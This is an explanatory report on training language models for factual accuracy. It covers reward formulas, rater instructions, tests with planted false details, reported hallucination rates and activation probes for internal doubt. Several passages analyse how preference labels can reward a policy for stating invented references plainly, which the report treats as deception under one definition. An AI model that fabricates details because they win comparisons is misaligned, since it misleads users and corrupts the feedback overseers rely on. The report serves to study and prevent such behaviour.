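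Another way to keep answers informative is to reward detail and relevance directly. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper that first appeared in August 2025, used this reward:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ · [1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0]

F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and an LLM judge decides the comparison in the last term. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero, but it also gives longer answers a slight advantage at the same precision.

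To see how these terms interact in the insulin answers, suppose B makes 30 true claims, D makes 15, the reference counts as one more claim in A and C, and the checker makes no mistakes.

| Answer | True claims | All-or-nothing | F/(T + 1) | With detail (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 31 | 0 | 0.938 | 1.281 |
| B | 30 of 30 | 1 | 0.968 | 1.311 |
| C | 31 of 31 | 1 | 0.969 | 1.315 |
| D | 15 of 15 | 1 | 0.938 | 1.215 |

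Every score ranks A below B and C. The all-or-nothing score rates D equal to those fuller answers, while the graded scores do not. The first term alone gives A and D the same score, and the detail term puts A ahead, so a long answer with a fabrication outscores a shorter accurate one. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on how much harm the fabrication does.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

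| Terms in the reward | Share of claims true | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

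Without the relevance term, answers were worst when factual scores were highest. When asked about Leon Wildes, an early version of the model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues' main model uses precision and relevance, with the detail weight set to zero. It made half as many false claims as the original model and a larger number of true ones.

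These results also help explain the poor quality of the graded run in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. That paper describes its graded reward as VeriScore alone, so the comparison may not apply to a reward that includes relevance.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had less success when they later tried to reproduce the method in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, training for a tenth of the published number of steps. The share of true claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of true claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The run was too short to refute the original result. More worryingly, 36% of the trained model's biographies contained claims that were supported by the evidence but irrelevant to the prompt.

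Amatya and colleagues then trained a single model with five published methods, not including Binary RAR. Except in two long-form cases, none was significantly better than the untrained model on their common benchmark. They also rebuilt FLAME, the method by Lin and colleagues that ranks answers by their share of true claims. They reproduced its gain in accuracy, but its AlpacaEval win rate against ordinary training was 37.7%, versus the published 51.2%.

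Common measures of factuality also count true but irrelevant claims as successes. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims, the share of true claims fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. Some of the gains from graded rewards may therefore come from padding answers with irrelevant truths.

### Rewarding facts the model already knows

Lin and colleagues' pilot study showed that training on accurate answers can teach a model to fabricate if the answers contain facts it doesn't know. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this by building the reward from the model's own knowledge. They sample eight answers to each question from the original model, split them into claims, and check the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist of true things the model can already say. The researchers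 also train a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true, so they don't need to run searches during reinforcement learning.

The method, KLCF, rewards an answer for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the small model rates as true. In the best version, the first two each had a weight of one quarter and the third had a weight of one half. Smaller terms covered general quality, format and length.

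On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the original Qwen2.5-14B had a precision of 43.5%. Rewarding only the truth estimate raised this to 72.4%, but recall, the number of true claims relative to a target of 32, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. Rewarding only the checklist kept recall at 0.678 but left precision at 42.4%. Combining the two rewards gave 55.2% precision and 0.681 recall. On another set of questions, a judge preferred the combined model's answers to the original's 94.6% of the time, though the original was a weak baseline, a pretrained model prompted with ten examples.

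For the insulin question, the checklist would include the 1922 report only if the original model had cited it at least once in eight tries and Wikipedia confirmed it. Training would therefore give the policy little incentive to imitate citations it hasn't learned. But the small model judges an invented reference from memory, so it might accept one that looks ordinary. The researchers also acknowledge that limiting the checklist to facts the original model can produce could reinforce that model's mistakes.

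### Factuality as a gate in judging rules

Developers can also give factual errors priority in a judge's instructions. In *Beyond Rubrics*, a language model studied 100 example comparisons and then wrote judging instructions, including the strict rule that any hallucinated detail makes an answer inferior. The instructions describe factual accuracy as a gatekeeper and require the judge to compare the facts before considering length or style. The judge may accept minor imprecision only if no better answer exists.

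With the full instructions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the factual questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 52.2% to 64.3%, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 69.1% to 84.4%. The rule was one of eight principles in the instructions, so it may account for only part of the gain. The judges had no search engine.

Compared with no instructions, the same instructions raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 6% and 11% on two sets of chat comparisons, but lowered it by 9% on a third and by 8% on a test of whether answers stay on topic. So a gate of this kind is best limited to questions where facts matter most.

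*Baichuan-M3* uses a softer version in training. The reward combines a score for the medical task with a penalty for factual errors, and the weight of the penalty depends on how well the answer did on the task.

### Whether whole-answer penalties punish true statements

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, object that training on whole-answer scores would "inadvertently penalize" answers that are mostly right. The BALTO paper uses the same argument to support penalizing single tokens. The objection is correct for any one update, but most of the unfair penalty is noise rather than bias, so it averages out over many updates.

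The penalty does not average out for true claims that appear mainly alongside false ones. Suppose the policy sometimes adds a passage about Banting's early career, with four claims that are always true and one that is true 60% of the time. Including the passage multiplies the expected all-or-nothing reward by 0.6, so training discourages all five claims. A penalty on the doubtful claim alone would not discourage the other four.

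Ma and colleagues tested their view on questions from Tencent's search engine, with supporting documents. Annotators marked each sentence as correct or incorrect, and the researchers trained one reward model on those marks and another on scores for whole answers. The sentence-level model identified the worst answer to a question 34.8% of the time, and the whole-answer model 32.2%. A version that also reasoned about the documents reached 36.9%. The advantage was larger in finding individual false sentences (an F1 score of 0.32 against 0.26, where 1 is perfect), but the whole-answer model could only give every sentence in an answer the same score. None of these models was good at finding errors, which limits their use because a sentence-level penalty helps only if it falls on the right sentence.

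The two sides also tested different tasks. In Binary RAR, the policy answers from memory and only the checker sees the documents. If the policy can't state a fact correctly, leaving it out is often the best option, so a reward that encourages omission does little harm. BALTO and Ma and colleagues used questions where the model has the documents too. It can usually copy the correct fact from them, so omitting it makes the answer needlessly worse.

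Wang and colleagues trained on both kinds of question in equal numbers, and their strict reward reduced coverage. Their tests don't show whether a sentence-level penalty would have avoided this. In the RLFH comparison, however, where the model also answered from memory, rewards for single statements worked better than rewards for whole answers.

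## How to set up and test a labelling scheme

A developer can test whether a labeling scheme penalizes fabricated details before training a model on the labels. The developer plants false details in good answers, mixes those answers into raters' ordinary work and counts how often raters choose them. The results depend on the raters' instructions, the questions they answer and the help they get, so the developer has to settle these first.

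### What to tell raters

Developers who buy preference labels agree on written instructions with the vendor. Lambert describes these as intricate documents covering details, corner cases and priorities. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT are a popular public example, but OpenAI put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness in the training labels. A rater following that priority could notice the invented reference in answer A and still prefer A to the shorter answer D.

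To penalize fabrication, a developer has to reverse the priority in the written instructions for raters. One workable rule is that when both answers address the question, raters must reject an answer containing a specific detail they have found to be false, however well written it is. If the rule also applied when only one answer addressed the question, raters would have to prefer an accurate answer that ignores the question. When both answers contain a false detail, raters can choose on other grounds, but they should mark the false detail in both so that the preferred answer isn't mistaken for an accurate one.

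Raters also need a rule for claims they cannot check. In their fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues let people rate a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not requiring attribution, or say that they couldn't confidently assess it. To score the raters, the researchers counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate, which is reasonable for that purpose but could be a bad rule for training labels.

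Suppose a set of answers contains 100 references, 10 of them invented. Raters search for all of them and fail to find 8 of the invented ones and 9 real but obscure ones. Treating "not found" as false would penalize the 9 real references along with the 8 invented ones, while treating it as true would let those 8 through. It is better to keep "not found" as a separate label and send those 17 references to someone with more time or better library access. The developer can leave any pair with an unsettled reference out of training until that person has checked it.

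### Which questions to ask

The simplest label is a choice between two answers, and for overall quality it seems to work better than a detailed rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work, following instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth of analysis, completeness and nuance. Each lawyer compared outputs in pairs on some tasks and scored them individually with a rubric on others.

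| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation (1 is perfect) is so high for comparisons because it combines all the lawyers' judgments on a task. Individual choices matched the intended order only about two-thirds of the time.

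Much of the advantage may also come from length, since the better outputs tended to be longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which output was longer. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better work. If the same share applied to the main result, the lawyers would have put only about 56% of pairs in the intended order without the effect of length, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. This adjustment may underestimate the lawyers' judgment, because longer legal work is often better because it covers more.

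The experiment doesn't show whether comparisons catch fabricated details, because factual accuracy wasn't one of the six respects. An "excellent" memo that cited an invented case would still count as excellent. The rubrics did subtract points for hallucinations and other faults, but when GPT-5.4 applied them, its deductions offset the extra points that better outputs had earned. Removing the deductions brought the scores much closer to the intended order. A developer worried about invented citations might still want to keep them, provided they were for real errors.

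Rubrics can favor length too, because a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this on HealthBench Professional, a medical test scored by rubric, by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the correction lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8.

None of these overall scores isolates an invented detail, so a developer also needs a question about accuracy, preferably asked alone, because Wu and Aji's results suggest that raters and judges mix accuracy with other qualities. UltraFeedback and Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets both include separate ratings of this kind. But this information is easily lost when ratings are turned into preference pairs. Lambert describes a simple method that pairs the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. If A scores 5 for helpfulness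 and 3 for accuracy, and D scores 3 and 4, A has the higher average and is preferred despite its lower accuracy rating. The developer could instead drop every pair whose preferred answer has the lower accuracy rating.

Raters can also mark the false words, which makes the localized methods described earlier possible. When Beck and colleagues also required a correction, workers reported fewer errors but raised fewer false alarms, and overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Corrections are therefore worth the effort for a developer who plans to train on corrected pairs, but marks are enough to measure how often answers contain a fabricated detail.

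### What help to give raters

Evidence helps raters more reliably than an AI system's verdict does. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims written to be hard to verify. Some workers saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some also saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

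| Help | Accuracy, all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Workers did equally well overall with explanations and with passages, but they were much faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 for passages. When the explanation was wrong, though, they did worse than with no help. Showing them both the passages and the explanation was no better than showing the passages alone.

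By these figures, explanations give higher overall accuracy than passages once the model is right more than about 70% of the time. Models of late 2026 should easily exceed that on ordinary claims, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose explanations. But when an explanation is wrong, every rater who reads it is inclined to accept the same false detail, so collecting more labels doesn't correct the error.

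Jain and colleagues found the same pattern among sentences for which their AI fact-checker had low confidence. When the fact-checker was right, showing raters its search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was about the same with this help (64.0%) as without it (61.5%). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when it was right, but lowered accuracy significantly when it was wrong.

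By a later round, the raters had gained experience and the quoted evidence no longer helped them. The full output, with the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether the help still works.

People still have trouble catching errors made by newer models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had gotten right but did not rise significantly on those it had gotten wrong. Many of the questions were about reasoning or specialist knowledge, so these figures don't measure how often people detect false details.

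Models may be better than people as a first check on simple facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini was right 98.3% of the time, while the majority answer from several people was right 81.7% of the time. People can then concentrate on the doubtful cases, if the model's confidence identifies them. Confidence did identify them in Jain and colleagues' experiments, but in Xu and colleagues' tests, passing low-confidence questions to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

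Raters also need time to use the evidence. A developer could save some of that time by having them check only the details that appear in just one of the two answers, since a detail that both share shouldn't decide the comparison.

### Planting the false details

Planted errors should resemble the ones models make. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, describe a method from the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei. They sorted the errors in 234 published corrections into types, then wrote programs that insert similar errors into accurate articles. In two collections of false answers from language models, they also found that the models rarely got a unit or the size of a number badly wrong, and more often replaced a name with another of the same kind or a number with another of the same length.

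For a test of preference labels, the useful parts of the recipe are these:

- Replace a person, place or organization with another of the same type.
- Replace a number with a random one that has the same number of digits.
- Move a year by no more than five.
- Change every mention of the detail, so that the answer doesn't contradict itself.
- Remove replacements that mean the same as the original. An automatic filter for names and antonyms removed about 20% of the generated cases.
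- Include texts with no planted error.

Even GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of only 52% for finding the false words. F1 combines the share of false words a model finds with the share of its flags that are right.

The tester has to design fabricated citations separately, because newspaper corrections don't show how to invent them. An invented reference should have ordinary-looking authors, a title that fits the claim and a plausible journal, and someone should search for it to confirm that it doesn't exist. The tester could also cite real papers that don't support the claim, because these take longer to detect. People should check the original answers for errors as well, since an unnoticed one would spoil the comparison.

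Lambert recommends collecting labels on answers from the model in training or a closely related model, and the same model should write the answers for this test. He says a typical contract for preference data lasts six weeks, with the first weeks for calibration. Those first weeks are a good time to run the test, because the developer can still change the instructions before most of the labels arrive.

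Planted errors should be rare enough that raters don't start looking for them. If one pair in 20 has a planted error, a test with 400 such pairs requires 8,000 pairs in total, which is small next to the 80,000 or more in some training sets. The developer should keep the test pairs out of the training data so that the reward model isn't tested on pairs it was trained on.

### Which answers to compare

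Each planted detail needs four answers, as in the insulin example: A includes the invented detail, B leaves it out, C includes a real one, and D is shorter and accurate. Raters should see the two answers in each pair in random order, and no rater should see the same prompt twice.

The table shows the expected results if raters notice 28.56% of the inventions and the other values are as assumed earlier. The last column is the number of comparisons at which the expected result reaches two standard errors.

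| Comparison | What it tests | Expected result | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | whether adding an invented detail wins | A wins 47.6% | about 1,700 |
| A against C | whether raters prefer a real detail to an invented one | A wins 39% | about 85 |
| A against D | whether the invention hurts a fuller answer | A wins 62%, and B would win 67% | about 750, plus 750 of B against D |

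With 400 comparisons of each kind, only A against C would give a clear result. A developer who ran only that comparison might conclude that the scheme works, even though the labels barely discourage the model from inventing a reference when it could have given none. The comparison of A with D is also easy to misread without B as a control, because A's 62% combines the advantage of a fuller account with the penalty for the invention.

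With these sample sizes, the difference has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors, because half of all samples will show a smaller difference than expected. Doubling the sample sizes raises the chance to about 80%.

### How precise the detection rate is

The raters' choices show whether the labels penalize the invention, but not why. To learn why, the tester also needs to know what share of raters noticed it. If the scheme already has an accuracy question, the answers will show this. Otherwise the tester should ask a separate group of raters whether they noticed anything false, because the question prompts people to look for errors.

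Suppose raters notice 28.6% of 400 planted details. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.286 × 0.714 / 400) = 4.4 percentage points

The true rate then probably lies between 24.2% and 33.0%, slightly above the break-even rate of 23% in the insulin example. With 200 details, the margin would be 6.3 points and the interval would include 23%. To draw separate conclusions about numbers, names and citations, the tester needs about 400 of each. If the tester divides 400 details equally among the three types, the margin for each is 7.7 points.

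The calculation also treats the 400 judgments as independent, but a careful rater catches many errors and a careless one few. If each rater judges 20 planted details and results from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the 400 judgments give only as much precision as about 205 independent ones. The margin grows to 6.2 points, and the interval includes 23% again. Using more raters with fewer planted details each avoids most of this loss of precision. Judgments of the same error are also correlated, so 400 different errors are better than 40 errors shown ten times each.

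Raters flag some false details out of suspicion, without having spotted the error. If they also flag 10% of the true details in the unaltered answers, they would flag about 10% of the false details they missed. An apparent detection rate of 28.6% then means a real rate of (0.286 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 21%, which is below break-even.

The break-even rate is uncertain too, because it depends on how much raters like a reference they believe. If the same raters made the choices and answered the accuracy question, the tester can estimate this from the 286 cases in which they missed the invention. If they preferred A in 60% of those cases, the margin of error would be 5.7 points, which puts the break-even rate between 11% and 32%. A detection rate of 28.6% might or might not be enough. When the result is this close, the tester can settle it only by collecting more choices between A and B.

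### Testing the reward model and the policy

The same answers can test the reward model. The tester scores A, B, C and D for each prompt, then counts how often A scores below B and below C, with separate results for numbers, names and citations. The tester also records the size of the score gap, since a reward model can keep scoring the right answer higher while the gap shrinks.

Natural errors are harder for reward models to detect than induced ones, so the test should include both. To make a natural pair, fact-checkers find a fabricated detail in one of the policy's own answers and delete it. The original answer is the A in the pair, and the edited answer is the B.

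Comparing the two tests helps locate the problem. If raters usually reject the invented detail but the reward model doesn't give it a low score, the labels contain the information and the reward model can't use it, perhaps because it can't distinguish an invented journal from an obscure one. Giving the model access to a search engine would then probably help more than giving raters new instructions. If raters accept the invented detail but the reward model gives it a low score, the model is probably relying on facts from its pretraining, which may not help on obscure subjects.

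A good reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy, because training can increase the number of claims or teach the model to state unfamiliar facts. The developer should train two copies of the same starting model, one on the old labels and one on the new, and compare their answers to prompts that neither saw in training. The fact-checker should not be the one that supplied the labels or the reward. Distinguishing a 17% rate of answers with a false claim from a 12% rate takes about 400 answers from each copy. Rarer errors require a larger test, so distinguishing 5.8% from 4% takes about 1,150 answers from each.

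Raters should then judge some of the trained model's own errors. Wen and colleagues found that training can make errors harder to spot, so a scheme that passed on the old model's answers may fail on the trained model's.

### Three measures that can disagree

A developer needs three numbers to tell whether the policy has improved: the share of claims that are false (the claim-level rate), the share of answers with at least one false claim (the answer-level rate), and the share of the original model's true claims that the new model still makes. The first two can differ widely. If Answer A makes 31 claims and only the reference is invented, 3% of its claims are false, but the whole answer still counts toward the answer-level rate.

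Suppose a developer tests the original model and three trained versions on the same 100 prompts.

| Model | Claims | False claims | Answers with a false claim | Original true claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 | 60 (2.0%) | 40% | – |
| Writes twice as much | 6,000 | 72 (1.2%) | 48% | 92% |
| Writes a third as much | 1,000 | 25 (2.5%) | 20% | 32% |
| Same length, fewer errors | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 22% | 97% |

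The model that writes twice as much has a lower claim-level rate than the original, even though it makes more false claims and more of its answers contain one. The model that writes a third as much has the best answer-level rate and the worst claim-level rate. It also loses two-thirds of the true information, which neither rate measures. Only the last model improves on the original by both rates and keeps nearly all of the original's true claims.

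The third measure should count how many of the original true claims remain, not the total number of true claims. A model that writes twice as much would score best on the total, even if everything it added was filler.

### How companies report these rates

Companies rarely report all three numbers for their models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* gave two of them for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to a summary by the website Aigazine. An AI grader with web access checked answers to thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations.

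| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

About one answer in 17 (5.8%) had a major error, even though only 0.8% of claims were wrong. If errors were independent, seven or eight claims per answer would be enough to produce that rate. Real answers may well contain more claims than that, but the rate is lower than independence would predict because errors cluster in the same answers and the second column leaves out minor ones.

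The hallucinations section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, covers a different test, which uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both. OpenAI notes that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the test selects difficult cases. The section doesn't give an error rate per claim or measure how much true information the answers contain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from October 2026, list the same test under hallucinations.

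Relative improvements are even harder to interpret. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on demanding questions about medicine, law and finance. If this refers to the number of false claims rather than their share of all claims, a model could achieve it just by writing answers about half as long.

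For short factual questions, Anthropic separates wrong answers from abstentions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. That figure doesn't show how often the model was wrong and how often it abstained. For a multilingual test, the summary also gives the share of incorrect answers, 12.1%, the lowest among the models compared. The difference between wrong answers and abstentions matters for training because a model that says it is unsure has not fabricated anything.

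Even a simple rate can be unstable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived versions of the post that announced GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first version, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run.

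Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of this test, not even the number of items. Without that number, readers can't judge how much of the change might be chance. The 95% interval around 4.2% would run from about 2.4% to 6.0% with 500 independent items, and from about 3.6% to 4.8% with 5,000.

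## What this means for training honesty

A model can make fewer false claims without becoming more honest, because honesty depends on whether it asserts things it has reason to doubt.

| | Model has reason to doubt the reference | Model has no reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference is invented | breach of honesty | honest mistake |
| Reference is real | lucky guess presented as knowledge | accurate and honest |

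The invented reference in answer A is therefore a breach of honesty only if the model internally represented it as a guess. If the model had learned the false reference from an inaccurate website, repeating it would be an ordinary mistake. A fact check can't distinguish these cases, and it gives full credit to a guess that happens to be correct.

Some definitions of deception don't depend on the speaker's mental state. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adopts one from earlier work by Park and colleagues, in which deception means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. By that standard, a policy that adds invented references because they win comparisons is deceptive even if it has no internal signal that they are invented. Both this definition and the narrower one based on the speaker's state are useful, but they require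 different evidence. The broader one can be applied using only the model's outputs and the training incentive, while the narrower one requires a way to detect the model's doubts about its claims.

### Signs of doubt inside the model

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for doubt in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They had open models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each of these details and marked it as supported or not. The researchers then fitted a linear probe, which gives each token a probability of belonging to an invented detail:

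p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at that token in one of the model's last layers, and w and b are fitted to Claude's labels. A detail's score is the highest p among its tokens.

On answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored an invented detail higher than a real one 87% of the time. Measures based on the model's word probabilities, or on sampling several answers and comparing them, did so only about 71% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the real details, the probe caught 65% of the invented ones, and a version that also adjusted the model's weights caught 72%.

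The labels were noisy. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Claude sometimes found too little evidence to decide, and the researchers counted those details as invented, so an obscure but real reference like the one in answer C could be mislabeled. However, this kind of noise would not create a signal where none existed.

It is less clear that the signal shows the model doubting its own words, because probes built on one model worked nearly as well on text that other models had written. The probes seem to respond mostly to text that looks false to a well-read reader, whoever wrote it. The signal still gives the writing model a reason to doubt the reference, but it doesn't show that the model guessed. The probe also uses activations at the invented words, so the sign of doubt may appear only after the model has written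 them. An honest model would then have to go back and correct itself, which is a different skill from leaving out a doubtful detail.

A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. As evidence that models do, Obeso and colleagues cite studies by Ferrando and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, which found directions in a model's activations that track whether it recognizes an entity and that influence whether it answers or abstains. This evidence is stronger because it is causal. But a model could recognize Frederick Banting and still fabricate a paper by him, so a signal of familiarity might even make the fabrication in answer A more likely.

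Obeso and colleagues used the probe to make Llama stop and abstain whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Its remaining answers to short factual questions were more often right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They also noticed, but did not measure, that some models whose weights they had adjusted to detect fabrications began to express uncertainty more often. Training on such signals, as Prasad and colleagues did, may therefore have some effect on honesty as well as accuracy.

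### Inventions as plain errors of knowledge

The case against calling fabrications dishonest is that most of them may be ordinary mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the most developed version. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid and false statements. For a model fresh from pretraining, they prove that

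error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that should be small after pretraining. For references, |V|/|E| is tiny because anyone can make up far more plausible papers than exist. So if the model would missort 10% of references, at least about 20% of the references it writes will be false. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

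Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Much of a bibliography also follows no pattern. For example, knowing how insulin works doesn't help anyone work out which journal published the 1922 report.

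This account convincingly explains where inventions come from, but not why a model states them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Ignorance explains the wrong dates, but it doesn't explain why the model answered despite that instruction. The paper treats this as a separate problem that arises after pretraining.

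The probes give a very rough idea of how many fabrications are honest mistakes, meaning that nothing inside the model marks them as doubtful. At a tolerable false-alarm rate, the probes missed about 30% to 35% of fabrications. A better probe would probably find signs of doubt in some of those, and some are labeling errors, but it would be surprising if none were honest mistakes.

### Why guessing pays

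Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers test them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed worked this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a scale, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

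Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A later version of the work appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

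Preference labels also set a confidence target, although nobody chooses it. In the insulin example, the target is only 20% when raters notice 28.56% of fabrications, so their labels would reward a model for citing a paper even if the model puts the chance that the paper exists at only 25%.

A model could also include the reference and say that it isn't sure of it, but raters seem to dislike this. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference datasets and found that people tended to reject answers with hedging words. Words expressing certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected answers. A reward model showed a similar pattern, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82. Invented references normally appear as plain statements, which is the style that does best.

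Not every study finds this in people. In the study by Lee and colleagues mentioned earlier, only LLM judges penalized uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, but it relies on older research for this claim.

The evidence on reward models is firmer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and compared the scores. A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced how often the models picked it over a wrong one, by 22.6% on average.

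Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the reward models. They found the direction in each model's activations that separates hedged from plain answers and removed it before calculating the score. Afterward, the models tended to score plain answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not. So the models already had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a general bias against hedging had masked it.

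Even a scale meant to measure honesty can still encourage guessing. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a rubric that gives three points out of five both to "I don't know" and to a confident answer with minor errors. Answer A would score the same as "I don't know" on honesty, and would presumably score higher on everything else.

Both pressures increase the appeal of an invented detail. If the user asks which paper reported the first insulin treatment, the model can't just omit the reference, as answer B does. It has to name a paper or admit that it can't identify one. If raters' dislike of that admission doubles the reference's appeal from 0.4 to 0.8 points, the break-even detection rate rises from 23% to 41%. At a detection rate of 28.56%, the answer with the invented paper then wins 56% of the time.

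Suppose raters also compare A with a copy that hedges the same reference. If those who believe the reference prefer A by 0.5 points, and those who notice that it is invented prefer the hedged copy by one point, A wins 52% of these comparisons, although it loses narrowly to B. Labels like these would train a model to state a doubtful reference plainly or leave it out, but not to say that it is doubtful.

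### When the rater cannot see the missing fact

Lang and colleagues turn the rater's limited view into a formal model. The rater sees an observation o, such as the text of an answer, but cares about the full situation s, which includes whether the reference exists. Not knowing s, the rater judges by an average over the possibilities:

apparent value of o = Σ B(s|o) × G(s)

B(s|o) is the probability the rater assigns to situation s after seeing o, and G(s) is the actual value of s to the rater. The rater chooses between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values in place of actual ones. With unlimited labels, training recovers these apparent values, and the policy that scores highest on them is the one that looks best to the rater.

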